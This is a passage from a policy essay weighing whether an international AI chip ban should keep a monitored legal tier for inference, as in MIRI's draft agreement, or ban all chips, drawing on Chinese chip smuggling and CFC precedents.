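A legal tier would also keep ordinary customers from turning to smugglers. Chinese brokers gained the customers they needed to grow when the H800 could no longer be bought legally. A total ban would send inference companies, universities and perhaps gamers around the world to smugglers too, and the larger smuggling network could supply the few buyers who wanted to train dangerous AI.

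If the legal tier were generous, most people seeking smuggled chips would have something to hide. Investigators could reasonably ask why anyone needed 500 unregistered H100s when they could rent the same chips from a monitored data centre. They could not reasonably ask this if there were no legal way to run a model.

### The case for having none

Under a total ban, any AI chips an inspector finds are a violation, but under MIRI's draft the inspector also has to work out what the chips are doing, whether they belong to a larger network and whether the owner has more elsewhere. Legal CFCs helped smugglers hide illegal ones in the 1990s, and small legal clusters could help hide smuggled chips in the same way, since a smuggled H100 looks exactly like one from a registered sale.

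A total ban would also give governments much more time to react if a country broke the agreement. If chips and factories were left intact, that country could start a large training run within days of expelling the inspectors. MIRI estimates that rebuilding the chips and the supply chain might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled them. MIRI still decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of all AI services.

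Commercial pressure can also raise the limit on which chips are legal. In December 2025, the US government approved sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Chipmakers and their customers would lobby in the same way against a worldwide limit, and a government would find it harder to make a small exception to a total ban than to raise a limit.

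The Chinese evidence favours a legal tier as a way to limit demand for smuggled chips, and none of the evidence here shows that a total ban would lead to less smuggling. MIRI's version of a legal tier looks better than open sale because it gives inference customers good chips without letting everyone pool them. The case against any legal tier has to rest on the danger of what people could do with legal chips.

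That danger depends on when the ban begins. MIRI's draft permits inference because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up the creation of a superintelligence much. Models have improved a lot since then. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a model can do dangerous work by itself, a small unmonitored cluster is enough to run it. Governments would then have to monitor or confiscate even those clusters, and the universities and small companies that own them would become possible customers for smugglers. The longer governments wait to agree on a ban, the less they can safely leave legal and the larger the black market they should expect.
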